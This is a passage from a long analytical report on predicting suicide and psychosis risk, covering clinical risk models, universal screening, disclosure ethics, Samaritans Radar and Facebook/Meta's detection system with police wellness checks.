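Both teams have a stake in the answer. Fazel helped develop OxMIS, and one of its two external validations appeared in the paper that introduced it. Nav Kapur and Keith Hawton, who worked with Spittal on the review, also did much of the research behind NHS England's guidance.

### The same model, judged twice

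The reviews reach different conclusions, but both found that the models rank people fairly well and that most of the research is poor. Both include Simon's model for suicide after a mental health visit, and they judge it differently.

Spittal and colleagues list its sensitivity as 48%, its specificity as 95.6% and its positive predictive value as 0.3%. In their view, a clinician cannot sensibly treat every flagged patient as if they were about to die. Just over half of the deaths come after visits with no flag.

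Seyedsalehi and colleagues count it among the five successful models, whose AUCs are similar to those of models for heart and lung disease. They also criticize earlier reviews for ignoring calibration.

The measure that matters depends on how the clinician uses the score. An accurate risk estimate of 0.3% may justify asking a few more questions, but it cannot justify a hospital admission and should never be a reason to send another patient home.

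The five successful models are also limited evidence against the original NICE rule, because OxMIS and the Simon models were built for people with severe mental illness or people visiting a clinic, not for people who have just harmed themselves. They are better evidence against NHS England's wider version.

### A score or a clinician's judgement

Spittal and colleagues warn that if hospitals use scores to allocate intensive treatment, most of it will go to the wrong people. They are comparing the model with perfect knowledge of who will die, which no service has. Seyedsalehi and Fazel compare it with current practice, in which clinicians make the same decisions without a tool. A mediocre model could still improve on current practice.

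It is unclear whether a model would do better than unaided clinical judgement, because neither review compared the two. Seyedsalehi and colleagues excluded studies of unaided judgement, so their review cannot show that models do better. NHS England's figure of four in five suggests that existing ratings miss most deaths, but nobody has run OxMIS on the same patients to see how many of those deaths it would have predicted. At Vanderbilt, patients' answers and the model's score together predicted attempts better than either did alone.

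Supporters of formulation can reply that its purpose is to find things that clinician and patient can change, not to offer a competing forecast. But NICE found no study comparing formulation with scoring either, so this part of its advice also rests on judgement. The evidence is somewhat better for the assessment as a whole, since NICE found that specialist psychosocial assessment reduced repeated self-harm over 12 months.

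### Whether there is enough help for everyone

The strongest reason not to use risk scores is that some treatments work without them. Spittal and colleagues cite studies in which CBT reduced repeated self-harm among patients who had not been ranked by risk, though NICE found this effect only at long-term follow-up. A hospital that can offer therapy to everyone has no reason to identify the 5% at highest risk.

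It may not be able to. Take the 1,000 people leaving hospital after self-harm in the earlier example, where the model flagged 122 and caught 80 of the 160 who harmed themselves again. Suppose that aftercare lowers everyone's risk by the same proportion:

- With 1,000 places, helping everyone prevents twice as many repeats as helping only the flagged patients.
- With 122 places, giving them to the flagged patients prevents about four times as many repeats as giving them out at random.

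Hospitals don't hand out places at random, so the real advantage of scores over clinicians' choices is probably smaller. The patients at highest risk may also not benefit most. Even so, the example shows why the people who favour scores are those who expect a shortage of places.

NICE faced this problem itself when it considered follow-up care. People are most likely to repeat self-harm within two or three days, and the committee agreed that following up everyone within 48 hours would be ideal. Because of concerns about staffing, NICE limited 48-hour follow-up to patients with "ongoing safety concerns". Clinicians must decide which patients have such concerns. This allocates care by risk, but it relies on the patient's present state and a conversation with the patient. NICE did no economic modelling for its advice on risk tools.

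Models may be accurate enough to be cost-effective. Spittal and colleagues discuss a simulation in which, at 95% specificity, contacting flagged patients was cost-effective at a sensitivity of 17% or more, and CBT at 36% or more. The average model in their cohort studies has a sensitivity of about 45%. Spittal and colleagues respond that more than half of the people who need help would still be below the threshold. This is a good objection to replacing general care with care for flagged patients, but a weaker one to giving flagged patients something extra.

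### Asking every patient

A hospital can also look for risk without a model by asking every patient directly. The largest test of this was at Parkland Health in Dallas. Psychiatric News reports the results, published in October 2026, from 5.2 million encounters between 2010 and 2020. Universal screening began halfway through that period.

| Encounters in which staff identified suicide risk | Before | After |
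|---|---|---|
| All settings | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| Outpatient clinics | 0.04% | 1.6% |

The outpatient rise matters most because nobody was asking these patients about suicide. In Pew Charitable Trusts' *Universal Screening Can Help Identify People at Risk for Suicide* (2022), the programme's leader said that people who die by suicide are more likely to have seen a primary care or emergency clinician than a psychiatric one.

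The study counted encounters, so people who came often may have inflated the figures. The closure of a nearby psychiatric facility in 2018 also sent more psychiatric patients to Parkland. The study measured how much risk staff found, not how many attempts they prevented. The fivefold rise therefore supports universal questioning as a way of finding people at risk, but it is no better evidence of saved lives than the rise in assessments at Vanderbilt.

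Screening and follow-up take a lot of staff time. Parkland completes 40,000 to 50,000 screenings a month, according to MDedge. At two minutes each, that would take about 1,500 hours, the time of nine or ten full-time staff. If 3.5% are positive, 1,400 to 1,750 encounters a month need a further conversation. The VA's model flags about 6,300 patients a month nationwide. But using a model doesn't always mean less follow-up. Vanderbilt's flagged 8% of neurology visits, more than twice Parkland's rate.

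Results elsewhere are similar. *Retrospective Evaluation of the Implementation of Universal Suicide Risk Screening for Youth* covers 13,566 screenings of patients aged 10 to 21 who came for surgery or other procedures. Of these, 494 (3.6%) were positive and 7 indicated imminent risk. *Barriers to and Facilitators of Implementing Suicide Risk Screening* reports interviews with 55 staff from 15 children's clinics, who described shortages of time and staff, burnout, and frustration at having no solution to offer a child who screened positive. Finding more people at risk, whether by screening or with a model, does little good if there is nowhere to send them.

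Questionnaires also predict later suicide poorly, as *Beyond Risk Prediction* notes, but it still supports universal screening in emergency departments and specialist mental health services, where risk is higher. A positive answer is useful in a way that a risk score is not, because the patient has chosen to tell someone about distress they feel now, and a clinician can respond to that whether or not an attempt would have followed.

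A negative answer is much less useful, because at least half of people with suicidal thoughts do not disclose them. NHS England tells clinicians not to take a denial at face value and says direct questions are never enough on their own. Staff at Parkland identified risk in fewer than 1% of encounters with Spanish-speaking patients even after screening began, which may reflect problems of language or trust. A model could flag some patients who deny suicidal thoughts, but it would also miss many people who rarely use health services.

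## Predicting psychosis before it appears

England's advice against risk scores concerns suicide and self-harm. In 2018 the South London and Maudsley NHS trust began scoring patients for their risk of a first episode of psychosis, in which a person loses contact with reality. The trust already ran OASIS, a specialist clinic for people at risk, but *Real World Implementation of a Transdiagnostic Risk Calculator* (Fusar-Poli, Oliver and colleagues, 2019) reports that the clinic had seen only 5% of the trust's first-episode patients before they became psychotic. *Improving the Detection of Individuals at Clinical Risk for Psychosis* notes that the people the clinic missed were already under the care of a mental health team. The researchers therefore built a calculator to find such people in the trust's records.

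### Four facts from the record

The calculator covers patients aged 14 or over who receive a first diagnosis of a mental disorder at any of the trust's services. It excludes people whose disorder is already psychotic or has a physical cause, but includes those who have had a brief psychotic episode that passed. It uses age, sex, ethnicity and diagnosis, which clinicians record anyway, and lets the effect of age differ between men and women.

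The formula is a Cox model, which uses weighted facts, as Simon's model does, to predict how quickly an outcome arrives:

rate of psychosis = baseline rate × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

The model in *Real-world implementation of precision psychiatry* (Oliver, Spada and colleagues, 2021) predicts a rate of psychosis about 7.5 times as high for a patient with bipolar disorder as for an otherwise identical patient with an anxiety disorder. The predicted rate for a Black patient is 2.7 times that for an otherwise identical White patient.

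Psychosis is more common in some ethnic minorities in Western countries, so dropping ethnicity would probably make the calculator less accurate. But the calculator predicts clinicians' diagnoses, so if they diagnose psychosis more readily in Black patients, its weights will reflect that tendency too. The US Department of Veterans Affairs removed race from its suicide model.

The threshold was a 5% risk of psychosis within two years. The researchers chose it after talking to the trust's clinicians, but they call it arbitrary and do not recommend it for clinical use.

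### What happened to 117 flagged patients

Each week from May 2018 to April 2019, the computer scored the trust's new patients. The research team emailed the clinicians of patients who scored above the threshold, and telephoned clinicians who did not reply. The clinician then decided whether to offer the patient a face-to-face assessment for psychosis risk. No one asked the patient for consent until that point, after the scoring, as in Simon's outreach trial.

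| Stage | Patients |
|---|---|
| Scored | 3,722 |
| Above the threshold | 117 |
| Clinician received an alert | 115 |
| Clinician replied | 89 |
| Still eligible for the study | 71 |
| Referred for assessment | 39 |

The study's main result was that 77% of clinicians replied, a third of them only after a phone call. Replacing the identification number in the email with the patient's name raised the share who answered by email from 38% to 59%. Most patients whom clinicians did not refer were too ill at the time for a research assessment.

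The main report does not state how many of the 39 the clinic found to be at risk, which is the number that matters most for patients. In the report's follow-up of patient records, an estimated 12% of the flagged patients developed psychosis within six months, compared with 1.6% of everyone scored. Nine of the 38 scored patients who became psychotic in that time had been above the threshold, a sensitivity of about 24%.

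These figures are less impressive given who the flagged patients were. Of the 88 left after exclusions, 62 had bipolar disorder and 22 had already had a brief psychotic episode. None had an anxiety disorder, although that was the most common diagnosis among the patients scored. A rule that referred everyone with bipolar disorder or a brief psychotic episode would have picked out 145 people, and it is unclear how much the calculator adds to that rule.

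The study also can't show that referral helped. An estimated 9% of referred patients and 15% of the others developed psychosis, but this difference could easily be due to chance, and clinicians had not referred the most acutely ill patients. Oliver and colleagues suggest that clinicians tend to be too optimistic about their patients, which fits poorly with the main reason clinicians gave for not referring.

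### Evidence since the first study

NIHR ARC South London, a publicly funded research partnership, describes a follow-on study that was to score patients in two London boroughs and provide usual care in two others. It was due to finish in December 2024, and no results seem to have appeared. Its stated aim was again to test feasibility and acceptability, though it would also count referrals and new cases of psychosis.

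Researchers have tested the calculator more thoroughly on old records. The usual measure is Harrell's C, a version of AUC for outcomes that occur at different times. The original calculator scored between 0.73 and 0.79 in British tests and 0.68 in an American one. A later version, which adds 14 items that software finds in clinicians' notes, including cannabis use, poor sleep and paranoia, scored 0.85 in London.

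That version did worse in a new area. In *Local adaptation and validation of a transdiagnostic risk calculator*, Ford, Stone and colleagues (2025) applied it to 63,922 patients in south-east England, where it scored 0.71. Clinicians there mostly entered diagnosis codes only for patients admitted to hospital, so the team also had to extract diagnoses from the notes. They excluded 30% of otherwise suitable patients because their age, sex or ethnicity was missing. A service relying on the calculator would have no forecast for these people.

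A feasibility trial is under way in the same region. In the slides *Transdiagnostic risk calculator for automatic detection of individuals at-risk of psychosis*, Oliver shows the service posting information directly to the flagged patient, which differs from the last step in London. Ford and colleagues say clinicians are reviewing high-risk patients during the pilot. Older members of their advisory panel had asked for such a review, while younger people liked that a calculator applies the same rule to everyone.

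### A crisis 28 days ahead

Birmingham and Solihull's mental health trust tried a shorter-range forecast for people already known to be mentally ill. *Machine learning model to predict mental health crises from electronic health records* (Garriga, Mas and colleagues, 2022) describes a model trained on 17,122 patients with at least two past crises each, meaning episodes that needed urgent care or admission. Every week the model estimates the chance of a new crisis within 28 days. Its AUC was 0.80, compared with 0.75 for a simple regression on diagnosis and the time since the last crisis.

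At a threshold that catches 58% of crises, the model's specificity is 85%. Crises follow about 4% of patient-weeks, so roughly one flag in seven would be right. The model was less accurate for Black patients than for White patients (its AUC was 7% lower), and the researchers did not try to explain why.

For six months the team sent each of four community teams a fortnightly list of the 25 patients with the highest scores. The 60 clinicians, mostly nurses, reported on 1,011 cases:

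- They called the prediction useful in 64% of cases, most often for managing their caseload.
- They said it helped them try to prevent a crisis in 19%.
- They planned a new contact with the patient in about one case in eight. In most of the others they were already managing the risk.
- In one team, clinicians found the prediction of no use in 71% of cases, compared with under 30% in each of the other three.

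Nobody can tell from these ratings whether the lists prevented any crises. If a nurse phones a patient and the patient stays well, the nurse does not know whether that would have happened without the call. Garriga and colleagues reply that it would have been unethical to let clinicians see a prediction and do nothing. But they could have given the lists to some teams and not to others, as the Vanderbilt trial did with its pop-ups. No such trial seems to have followed, although NHS trusts have a similar 28-day tool, described in *Derivation and Validation of the Management and Supervision Tool (MaST)* (Patel, Oram and colleagues, 2022).

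### A forecast for someone who came about low mood

The Birmingham lists gave staff information about people who had already been through several crises, but a psychosis score can concern someone who has never thought of themselves as at risk. Whether such a person should hear the forecast depends partly on what ethicists call the right not to know, a person's claim to be spared information about their own future health.

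In *Predicting risk of psychosis in primary care*, Strelchuk, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) showed a prototype called P Risk to 10 GPs, 6 specialists in early psychosis and 13 patients, and asked for their views. P Risk would run on a GP's computer. When the GP entered a code for a problem such as depression, P Risk would estimate the patient's risk of psychosis over five years and prompt the GP to ask more questions.

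One GP was firmly against telling patients they were at risk of psychosis. The GP said an anxious person might come to see themselves as a "ticking time bomb", and that the news would be no more useful than telling everyone in their fifties that they are at risk of cancer. A patient imagined coming in with low mood, being asked about seeing things that other people don't see, and wondering "Do they think I'm crazy?" Another patient said the word psychosis made people think of "psycho" and serial killers.

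This objection is stronger because 19 in 20 people at the Maudsley threshold will not develop psychosis within two years, yet all 20 would have to live with the forecast. It may change how their families and doctors see them.

Surveys about genetic tests for bipolar disorder found the same worries, according to the systematic review *Real-World Implementation of Precision Psychiatry*. In one survey, patients and their spouses raised concerns about stigma, misuse of personal data and harm to jobs and finances. Respondents in another raised the lack of effective treatment.

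### Whether treatment justifies telling

People who favour telling patients argue that early treatment helps. NICE recommends a form of CBT for people at risk of psychosis, and Strelchuk and colleagues cite reviews in which early treatment made a first episode less likely. Fusar-Poli and colleagues are more careful and acknowledge "some uncertainty" about how well the available treatments work. Their caution is more credible because their own clinic offers this kind of care. They add that a person who becomes psychotic anyway may get treatment sooner if a service is already watching for it.

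Most of the patients accepted this argument, provided that treatment could help. One would find the news "quite terrifying" but would still want to hear it if treatment could lower the risk. Another said that if nothing could be done, "you're just kind of scaring a patient." That help is often unavailable, because only about half of England's early psychosis teams have funding to treat people who are merely at risk.

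Whether a risk score is useful to a patient also depends on what goes into it. A specialist suggested that a GP could tell a patient that their risk is 13% with cannabis and would be 6% without it. The prediction doesn't support that claim, because the weight for cannabis only reflects how much more often users develop psychosis. Some of that difference may come from other things about them, so stopping might lower the risk by less. A GP using the original Maudsley calculator could not have this conversation, since nobody can change their age or ethnicity. The version that uses clinical notes at least includes drug use and sleep.

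### Whether silence is kinder

A psychiatrist who withholds the forecast from a patient is also deciding for the patient. *Is It Ethical to Use Prognostic Estimates from Machine Learning* (Martinez-Martin, Dunn and Roberts, 2018) discusses a fictional psychiatrist, Dr K, whose model predicts with about 75% accuracy whether someone with a first episode of psychosis will be doing well or badly a year later. Dr K wonders whether telling patients would do more harm than good.

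They argue that hospitals should tell patients that predictive tools may be used in their care. They also warn against assuming that people with severe mental illness cannot cope with information or decide for themselves, because research has often found otherwise. They are less definite about disclosing the prognosis itself, and say it would help to first have data on how disclosure affects patients' distress and outcomes.

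Their case for telling patients is weaker when the illness has not appeared. Dr K's patients are in hospital with psychosis, and they or their families have a treatment to choose. The model helps with that choice, since patients with a poor forecast benefit more from two particular drugs. A person who went to a GP about low mood has not asked about psychosis and may have no treatment on offer. But the warning against assuming that people can't cope still applies, and a GP who refuses to tell anyone is guessing what each patient would want.

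A clinician might avoid the dilemma by acting on the score without mentioning it. The GP who objected to disclosure proposed this, suggesting that all such patients be given advice on sleep and drugs. The approach works well for that kind of help, since a depressed patient who sleeps badly has enough reason to accept it without knowing the score.

Offering help without mentioning the forecast stops working when the help is specific to psychosis. A clinician at the Maudsley could not honestly offer an appointment at a clinic for people at risk of psychosis without saying what the clinic was for. The extra questions that P Risk prompts also reveal the forecast, as the patient with low mood noticed. Clinicians in the interviews wanted to begin by explaining psychosis, but patients wanted them to avoid the word and talk about symptoms. Starting with symptoms may be gentler, but a patient has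 not really agreed to therapy for psychosis risk if no one has mentioned psychosis.

Asking flagged patients whether they want to know their risk would hint that they had been flagged, so, as with outreach, a GP practice would have to ask all its patients before calculating any scores. Two patients from ethnic minorities suggested instead that a specialist should break the news, and only after confirming the risk. This would spare many wrongly flagged patients from being told they were at risk, though patients would still need a reason for seeing the specialist.

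### What young people say about being scored

Psychosis often begins in youth, as do depression and anxiety. For *‘It is just a prediction; it’s, like, not fact’*, Higson-Sweeney, Peycheva and Breedvelt (2026) interviewed 25 people in the UK aged 16 to 25 about risk scores for depression and anxiety, and most saw some value in them. A high score could lead someone to look after themselves earlier, or confirm to a person who was already struggling that someone had noticed.

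The same people thought a high score could make them watch themselves constantly, mistake ordinary sadness for a symptom and bring about what the score predicted. They also worried about low scores. One said being labelled low-risk during a bad spell would encourage him to dismiss what he was feeling.

Almost all the participants worried about privacy, and one feared that employers would reject applicants whose score marked them as likely to take time off. Participants thought data from their phones would give a more accurate picture than medical records, but they were less willing to share it. They wanted to choose whether to take part and whether to accept help afterwards, and they wanted to hear the result from a person. One participant gave an email saying "We think you should go to therapy" as an example of how not to do it. A posted letter, as in the Sussex plan, could get the same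 reaction.

These interviews provide limited evidence about psychosis. The researchers excluded anyone in acute distress, and they say views on psychosis need a separate study. Participants also imagined predictions more certain than real scores. One gave the example of a 90% chance of developing depression, far above the risk of most people whom the Maudsley calculator flags. People might mind a 5% forecast less, or see less point in having it.

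### A forecast about nine-year-olds

In September 2026 Orygen, an Australian youth mental health organisation, announced a model that predicts which children will make a first suicide attempt in adolescence. The researchers used data on more than 600 children aged 9 and 10 who already had suicidal thoughts, and tested 187 risk factors, from family circumstances to brain scans (Orygen, *New AI model can predict children at highest risk*, 2026).

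The model's flags are more likely to be correct in such a group because the base rate is high. Josh Nguyen, who led the study, says about a third of people with suicidal thoughts go on to attempt suicide. If that held for these children, five in six flags from the model in the earlier example would be correct. The one-third figure is general, though, and the share who make an attempt during adolescence may be smaller.

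The case for acting is also stronger than with the Maudsley calculator. According to Orygen, most of the main predictors are things clinicians can measure in routine care and try to change, such as anxiety, impulsivity and the severity of suicidal thoughts. A child with these problems needs help now, whatever happens at 15, and a therapist can treat the anxiety without mentioning a forecast.

But Nguyen wants to use the score to pick out children for more intensive help, and parents will ask why their child needs it. A nine-year-old can hardly decide whether to know the forecast. If the parents hear it, they make that choice for the child, who may learn of it years later or guess it from how closely they watch. Half of suicide deaths occur at the first attempt, Nguyen says, so parents have a strong reason to want to know, even though a child who finds out cannot unlearn the forecast.

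## Facebook, Samaritans Radar and the police at the door

Hospitals score records that patients gave them during treatment. In October 2014 Samaritans, a British charity that runs a telephone helpline, launched an app that flagged tweets by people who had never contacted it. The app ran for nine days. In 2017 Facebook started a far larger system, which can lead to the police being sent to a user's home. Facebook's parent company, Meta, still runs the system.

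### Nine days of Samaritans Radar

According to Samaritans, when a Twitter user signed up for Samaritans Radar, an algorithm searched the tweets of the people they followed for words and phrases that suggested distress. When it found one, it emailed the user a link to the tweet and advice on offering support. The charity wanted to give people a second chance to notice a worrying tweet from a friend.

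Nobody told people that the app was searching their tweets. Digiday (2014) reported 3,000 sign-ups and more than 1.6 million monitored accounts, or about 530 for each person who signed up. It also repeated The Register's figure that only 4% of the flagged tweets had proved genuine. That figure describes what the tweets meant, not what the people who wrote them went on to do, so it isn't a positive predictive value for suicide. A low figure is still what one would expect from searching for a list of phrases because, as the British Psychological Society points out, people often say they want to kill themselves when they are not distressed at all.

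Much of the criticism came from people with mental illness who used Twitter to support each other. Adrian Short's petition *Shut down Samaritans Radar* (2014) argued that a stalker or bully could sign up as easily as a friend, and would then get an email whenever the target was at a low point. It also said people were already censoring their tweets or leaving Twitter, which cut them off from friends who helped them. Samaritans mentioned both problems when it later explained why it had suspended the app. The petition also warned that some people would stop phoning the helpline, but gave no figures.

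After the first complaints, the charity offered an opt-out list. Short replied that people who had not heard of the app could not use the list, and those who had would have to let the charity record who they were. Samaritans suspended the app on 7 November, apologised a week later, and closed it for good in March 2015.

### Whether a public post needs consent

Samaritans defended the app by saying that it read only public tweets. The Register (2014) quotes the charity as saying that people tweet knowing the wider Twitter community can see them. The argument has some force, because a friend who reads a bleak tweet doesn't need permission to phone its author, and Radar only pointed subscribers to tweets by people they already followed.

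The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data regulator, rejected the argument in a letter to the charity in December 2014. The full text is in Information Rights and Wrongs' *ICO* (2015), a post by the data protection specialist Jon Baines. The ICO said that an organisation that takes personal information from a public page must still use it fairly. It thought people would not expect a few words in a tweet to trigger an email from Samaritans about their state of mind, and that such an email carried more weight than the tweet. It also doubted whether a system with so many false alarms could be fair. It concluded that Radar had risked causing distress and "was unlikely to be compliant with the Data Protection Act", although it had received no complaints showing that anyone had suffered harm.

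Samaritans' fallback argument was that lives were at stake. Baines replied in *Samaritans cannot deny being data controller for #samaritansradar* (Information Rights and Wrongs, 2014) that the legal exemption for "vital interests" covers emergencies in which nobody can reasonably get consent, such as when a patient is unconscious after a road accident. Samaritans could have built an app for people who wanted their own tweets monitored.

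Responsible Data notes that someone with few followers who posts a public tweet while most of them are asleep can reasonably expect almost nobody to see it, and Radar changed that. The digital rights group EDRi argued that the app's guess about a person was new personal data of uncertain accuracy, which that person had never agreed to let anyone produce or share.

EDRi's argument is stronger, because any search engine also makes an obscure tweet easier to find. It matches the difference between a hospital that checks a chart for an overdue test and one that adds a new claim about the patient's mind. Reading a public post needs no consent, but that doesn't settle whether an organisation may label the person who wrote it as possibly suicidal and send the label to others. The ICO did not say that labelling always needs consent. It advised using posts in ways the writer would expect, and not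 using them when in doubt and unable to ask.

### From a post to an emergency call

Facebook introduced live video in 2016, and dozens of users then broadcast suicide attempts, according to Marks's *Artificial Intelligence-Based Suicide Prediction* (2019), a longer article than his earlier essay on company systems. In November 2017 Guy Rosen, a Facebook vice president, announced that the company was extending its detection software beyond the United States. The system works in four steps:

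1. Software scores posts and live videos by how likely they are to express suicidal thoughts.
2. A post with a high enough score goes to a trained reviewer on Facebook's staff.
3. If the reviewer thinks the person may be at risk, Facebook shows them helplines and other support the next time they open the site.
4. If the danger seems imminent, a specialised team reviews the case again and may call the local emergency services. They then make a wellness check.

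Facebook's *Under the hood suicide prevention tools powered by AI* (2018) describes how its engineers built the software. They began with a list of phrases, as Samaritans had, and it too flagged jokes and complaints about homework. They then trained a model on posts that friends and family had reported, using reviewers' decisions as the right answers. The model splits text into chunks and weights each chunk by how much more often it appears in posts that reviewers judged suicidal than in the others.

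Friends' replies were a strong sign of how urgent a post was. The posts that most alarmed reviewers tended to get comments such as "Tell me where you are", while less urgent posts drew offers to talk. The engineers therefore scored the comments separately from the posts, then combined the scores with facts such as the time of day and the day of the week in a random forest, the kind of model used at Vanderbilt. They ran several models together to raise sensitivity and left reviewers to catch the remaining false positives.

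Facebook's score measures how closely a post resembles posts that its reviewers had judged suicidal. Unlike a hospital's risk score, it has no time window and was not trained on records of who attempted suicide, so nobody can check its calibration. Marks therefore objects that the software may only predict what users and moderators think suicide risk looks like. This is a good reason not to treat the score as a forecast. The objection matters less when someone announces an attempt on live video, because that person needs help regardless of any forecast.

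The argument that posts are public also applies less to Facebook than it did to Twitter, because many Facebook posts go only to friends. Marks notes that Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said in 2018 that the company's software scanned private messages, and infers that it may look for suicidal intent there too.

### 3,500 checks and no accuracy figure

Rosen (2017) reported in *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time* that the software had led to more than 100 wellness checks in a month. A year later, Antigone Davis, Facebook's head of safety, put the year's total at 3,500, or about ten a day, in MPR News' *Facebook increasingly reliant on A.I. to predict suicide risk*. That total excluded checks that began with another user's report.

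Facebook did not disclose how many of the 3,500 people had been in danger. Davis said releasing too many details might let people "play games with the system". That concern could justify keeping the model's weights secret, but nobody could trick the software by knowing what share of its alerts were real emergencies.

The company may not have known the figure either. A spokeswoman, Emily Cain, told Marks that Facebook usually does not learn how a check ended, because first responders usually keep that confidential. So when the World Economic Forum's *Facebook is using machine learning to prevent suicide* (2017) quoted the claim that the software was more accurate than people's reports, "accurate" presumably meant that Facebook's reviewers agreed with the software more often. It can hardly have meant that the software was better at finding people who would otherwise have died. The rate of agreement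 would still be worth publishing.

Facebook left the EU out from the start. In 2019 it approached Ireland's Data Protection Commission, its main regulator in Europe, about using the full system in the EU. The Journal's *'Needed further thinking'* (2021) reports that the commission had concerns about the legal basis and safeguards, and suggested consulting public health authorities first. In GDPR Report's *European privacy laws to blame for continued self harm content says Instagram* (2020), an Instagram executive said the concern under EU data protection law was that the software might be "making a judgement on someone's mental health".

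*An important step towards better protecting our community in Europe* (Mosseri, 2020) announced an odd compromise. Software in the EU could now make posts about suicide harder to find, or delete those it classified with high confidence as breaking the rules, but it could not send them to a reviewer. It could therefore hide a distressed person's post without bringing it to anyone who might help. The full system reached the UK in April 2022, when the EU still did not have it.

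### A worried friend or a computer program

Facebook's employees set out the company's case in an academic journal. In *Ethics and Artificial Intelligence*, Gomes de Andrade, Pawson and colleagues (2018) argue that hearing from those who care about them helps people in distress, and that Facebook is uniquely placed to make that connection because it already links them to their friends. They also describe the competing values the company weighed when designing the tools. Facebook's engineers add that friends report many worrying posts too late or not at all. Rosen said that reports the software marked as urgent reached local authorities twice as fast as others.

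This is a strong case for showing people a helpline or prompting a friend to get in touch, but a weaker one for calling the police, because the officer would be a stranger.

Marks objects that Facebook's internal ethics review happens only when the company chooses. He warns that police may escalate a tense situation or take someone to hospital against their will. American police may enter a home without a warrant if they reasonably believe that someone inside is in danger, so a secret prediction method could in effect give them grounds to enter. People who fear such a visit may stop talking honestly about suicide online. Marks wants companies to prefer referrals to counselling over police visits, let users opt out, and have independent committees monitor the results, but he doesn't ask for a ban.

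James Toomey, a legal scholar who once worked for a university police force, replied to Marks in *On Social Suicide Prevention, Don't Let the Perfect be the Enemy*. He argues that stopping someone in immediate danger is emergency work, not medicine. Friends, neighbours and passers-by already call the police when they are worried, but they miss people who hide their distress and send officers to students who forgot to ring their parents. Software that can analyse more of a person's behaviour "doesn't have to be all that much better to be an improvement". He sees no reason why health privacy law should bind Facebook when it doesn't bind a friend who phones the police.

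Toomey is right to compare the software with what people do now. But the software's alerts add to friends' calls rather than replace them. Even if the software is right more often than friends are, the extra visits could still do more harm than good, and only evidence about those visits can settle that. Mosseri gives a rough idea of how many visits are extra. Between August and October 2020, software was the first to detect more than 80% of the American accounts that the company referred to local organisations and emergency services, though friends might have reported some of them later.

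Toomey also rejects asking users to opt in, because he thinks people who refuse are more likely to be suicidal. In Gregory Simon's outreach trial, the patients who declined had the lowest risk of self-harm, which suggests that the opt-out that Marks's article proposes might lose few of the people in most danger. But people planning suicide may have more reason to refuse a possible police visit than a course of skills training.

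They also disagree about what kind of activity this is. Toomey calls it law enforcement. The psychiatrist John Torous and his colleagues argue, as reported in The London Economic, that Facebook's programme is medical research and should follow the same rules. If they are right, Facebook has been running an experiment on its users without an independent ethics board or published results. If Toomey is right, that doesn't follow, but police forces are also expected to answer for what happens when they enter someone's home.

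Toomey's last argument is that nobody has a right to attempt suicide without interference. *Suicide, Social Media, and Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter for a philosophy handbook, treats suicide as an act with varied motives, meanings and ethics, which makes a single automatic response harder to justify. In practice, the dispute is rarely about people who have calmly decided to die. Most people disturbed by a needless wellness check were probably never going to attempt suicide, and their interest is in not having police at the door.

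### 19,000 referrals a year

Meta's *Suicide prevention* page describes much the same process today, with pattern recognition, human review, offers of support and, in serious cases, a wellness check. Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026) reports that the company referred more than 19,000 cases to emergency services around the world in the previous year, or about 52 a day.

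This is more than five times the 2018 figure, but the 3,500 covered only cases that the software found, while the 19,000 seems to include posts that users reported. If software found 80% of the 19,000, as it did in the United States in 2020, the comparable figure would be about 15,000.

Meta has not said how many of the 19,000 people were in danger. The system saved about 190 lives that year if one referral in 100 prevented a death, or 1,900 if one in ten did.

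The law professor Ryan Calo told MPR News in 2018 that monitoring of this kind tends to begin with something everyone agrees is terrible and then spread to other things. Meta's next step still concerns suicide, but it extends to chatbot conversations, which are more private than public posts. The company is building a way to contact emergency services about conversations with its chatbot, Meta AI, alongside alerts to the parents of teenagers.

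### Alerts to the police in Uttar Pradesh

The most detailed account of what happens after a referral comes from Uttar Pradesh, India's most populous state, whose police have received Meta's alerts since 2022. In *Meta Flagged A Suicide Post. Police Had Minutes To Save The Man* (2026), the journalist Shefali Srivastava follows several cases. Meta emails a link to the police's social media centre in Lucknow. Officers there trace the account's phone number, find its location and pass the details to the local station, which tries to reach the person within 15 minutes. In one case Meta supplied the video, mobile number and location, according to The Week's *UP Police saves man after Meta flags suicide post on Instagram* (2025).

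Some of these visits very probably saved lives. In November 2025, just before midnight, police received an alert about a 22-year-old debt collector who had already begun a suicide attempt. When they reached his house, his parents had no idea anything was wrong. No friend or relative was going to call for help, which is the kind of case Facebook's engineers had in mind.

The police also publish a running total of lives saved. It stood at 1,315 in The Week's *UP cops foil college student's suicide bid in 16 mins* (2025), at 1,915 in NDTV's *UP police foils 22 year olds suicide attempt following alert from Meta* (2026) and at 3,011 in NDTV's *UP cops prevent suicide after Meta alert over Instagram post* (2026). The daily rate can be worked out from the dates:

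| Period | Lives the police say they saved | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 to 25 August 2025 | 1,315 | 1.4 |
| 26 August 2025 to 20 January 2026 | 600 | 4.1 |
| 21 January to 31 May 2026 | 1,096 | 8.4 |

Suicide attempts in the state are unlikely to have risen sixfold in this time. More likely, Meta sent more alerts or the police counted more of their visits as rescues. The officer who runs the social media centre told Srivastava that nobody had died before the police arrived. If most of these people had been minutes from death, officers would sometimes have arrived too late. The total therefore seems to count people the police visited after an alert, many of whom might have survived anyway.

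The latest rate is equivalent to about 3,050 lives a year, and India's National Crime Records Bureau recorded about 8,200 suicides in Uttar Pradesh in 2022. If everyone counted as saved would otherwise have died, the state's suicides should fall by more than a third, which would be visible in official statistics.

Officers do this work without training in mental health. One told Srivastava that there was no standard procedure for counselling. "You understand the situation and deal with it," the officer said. Samir Parikh, a psychiatrist who has worked with Meta in India, says officers can give a kind of first aid, provided the person can then get expert care. India has fewer than one psychiatrist per 100,000 people.

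A false alarm can also do harm. Police in one district went door to door with a student's photograph after Meta flagged her video. She told them she had posted it to get views and had not realised it was public. In another case, the danger was real, but officers could not find the 19-year-old because his phone was registered to someone else. They showed his video to people in his village until someone recognised him. The search may have saved him, but his neighbours now know about the video.

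### What police can do at the door

An officer who visits someone after a suicide attempt may also be there to enforce the law. The officer who counselled the debt collector in Uttar Pradesh encouraged him with examples from Indian women's cricket, but also gently warned him of legal consequences. When Marks wrote in 2019, Singapore could imprison a person for up to a year for attempting suicide, and Facebook had its Asia-Pacific headquarters there. Attempts were also illegal in Malaysia, Myanmar and Brunei. Under laws like these, a referral meant to save a person can also give the police evidence of a crime. Marks found no example of a prosecution that began with a Facebook alert, but Facebook rarely learns how a check ended, so it would be unlikely to hear of one.

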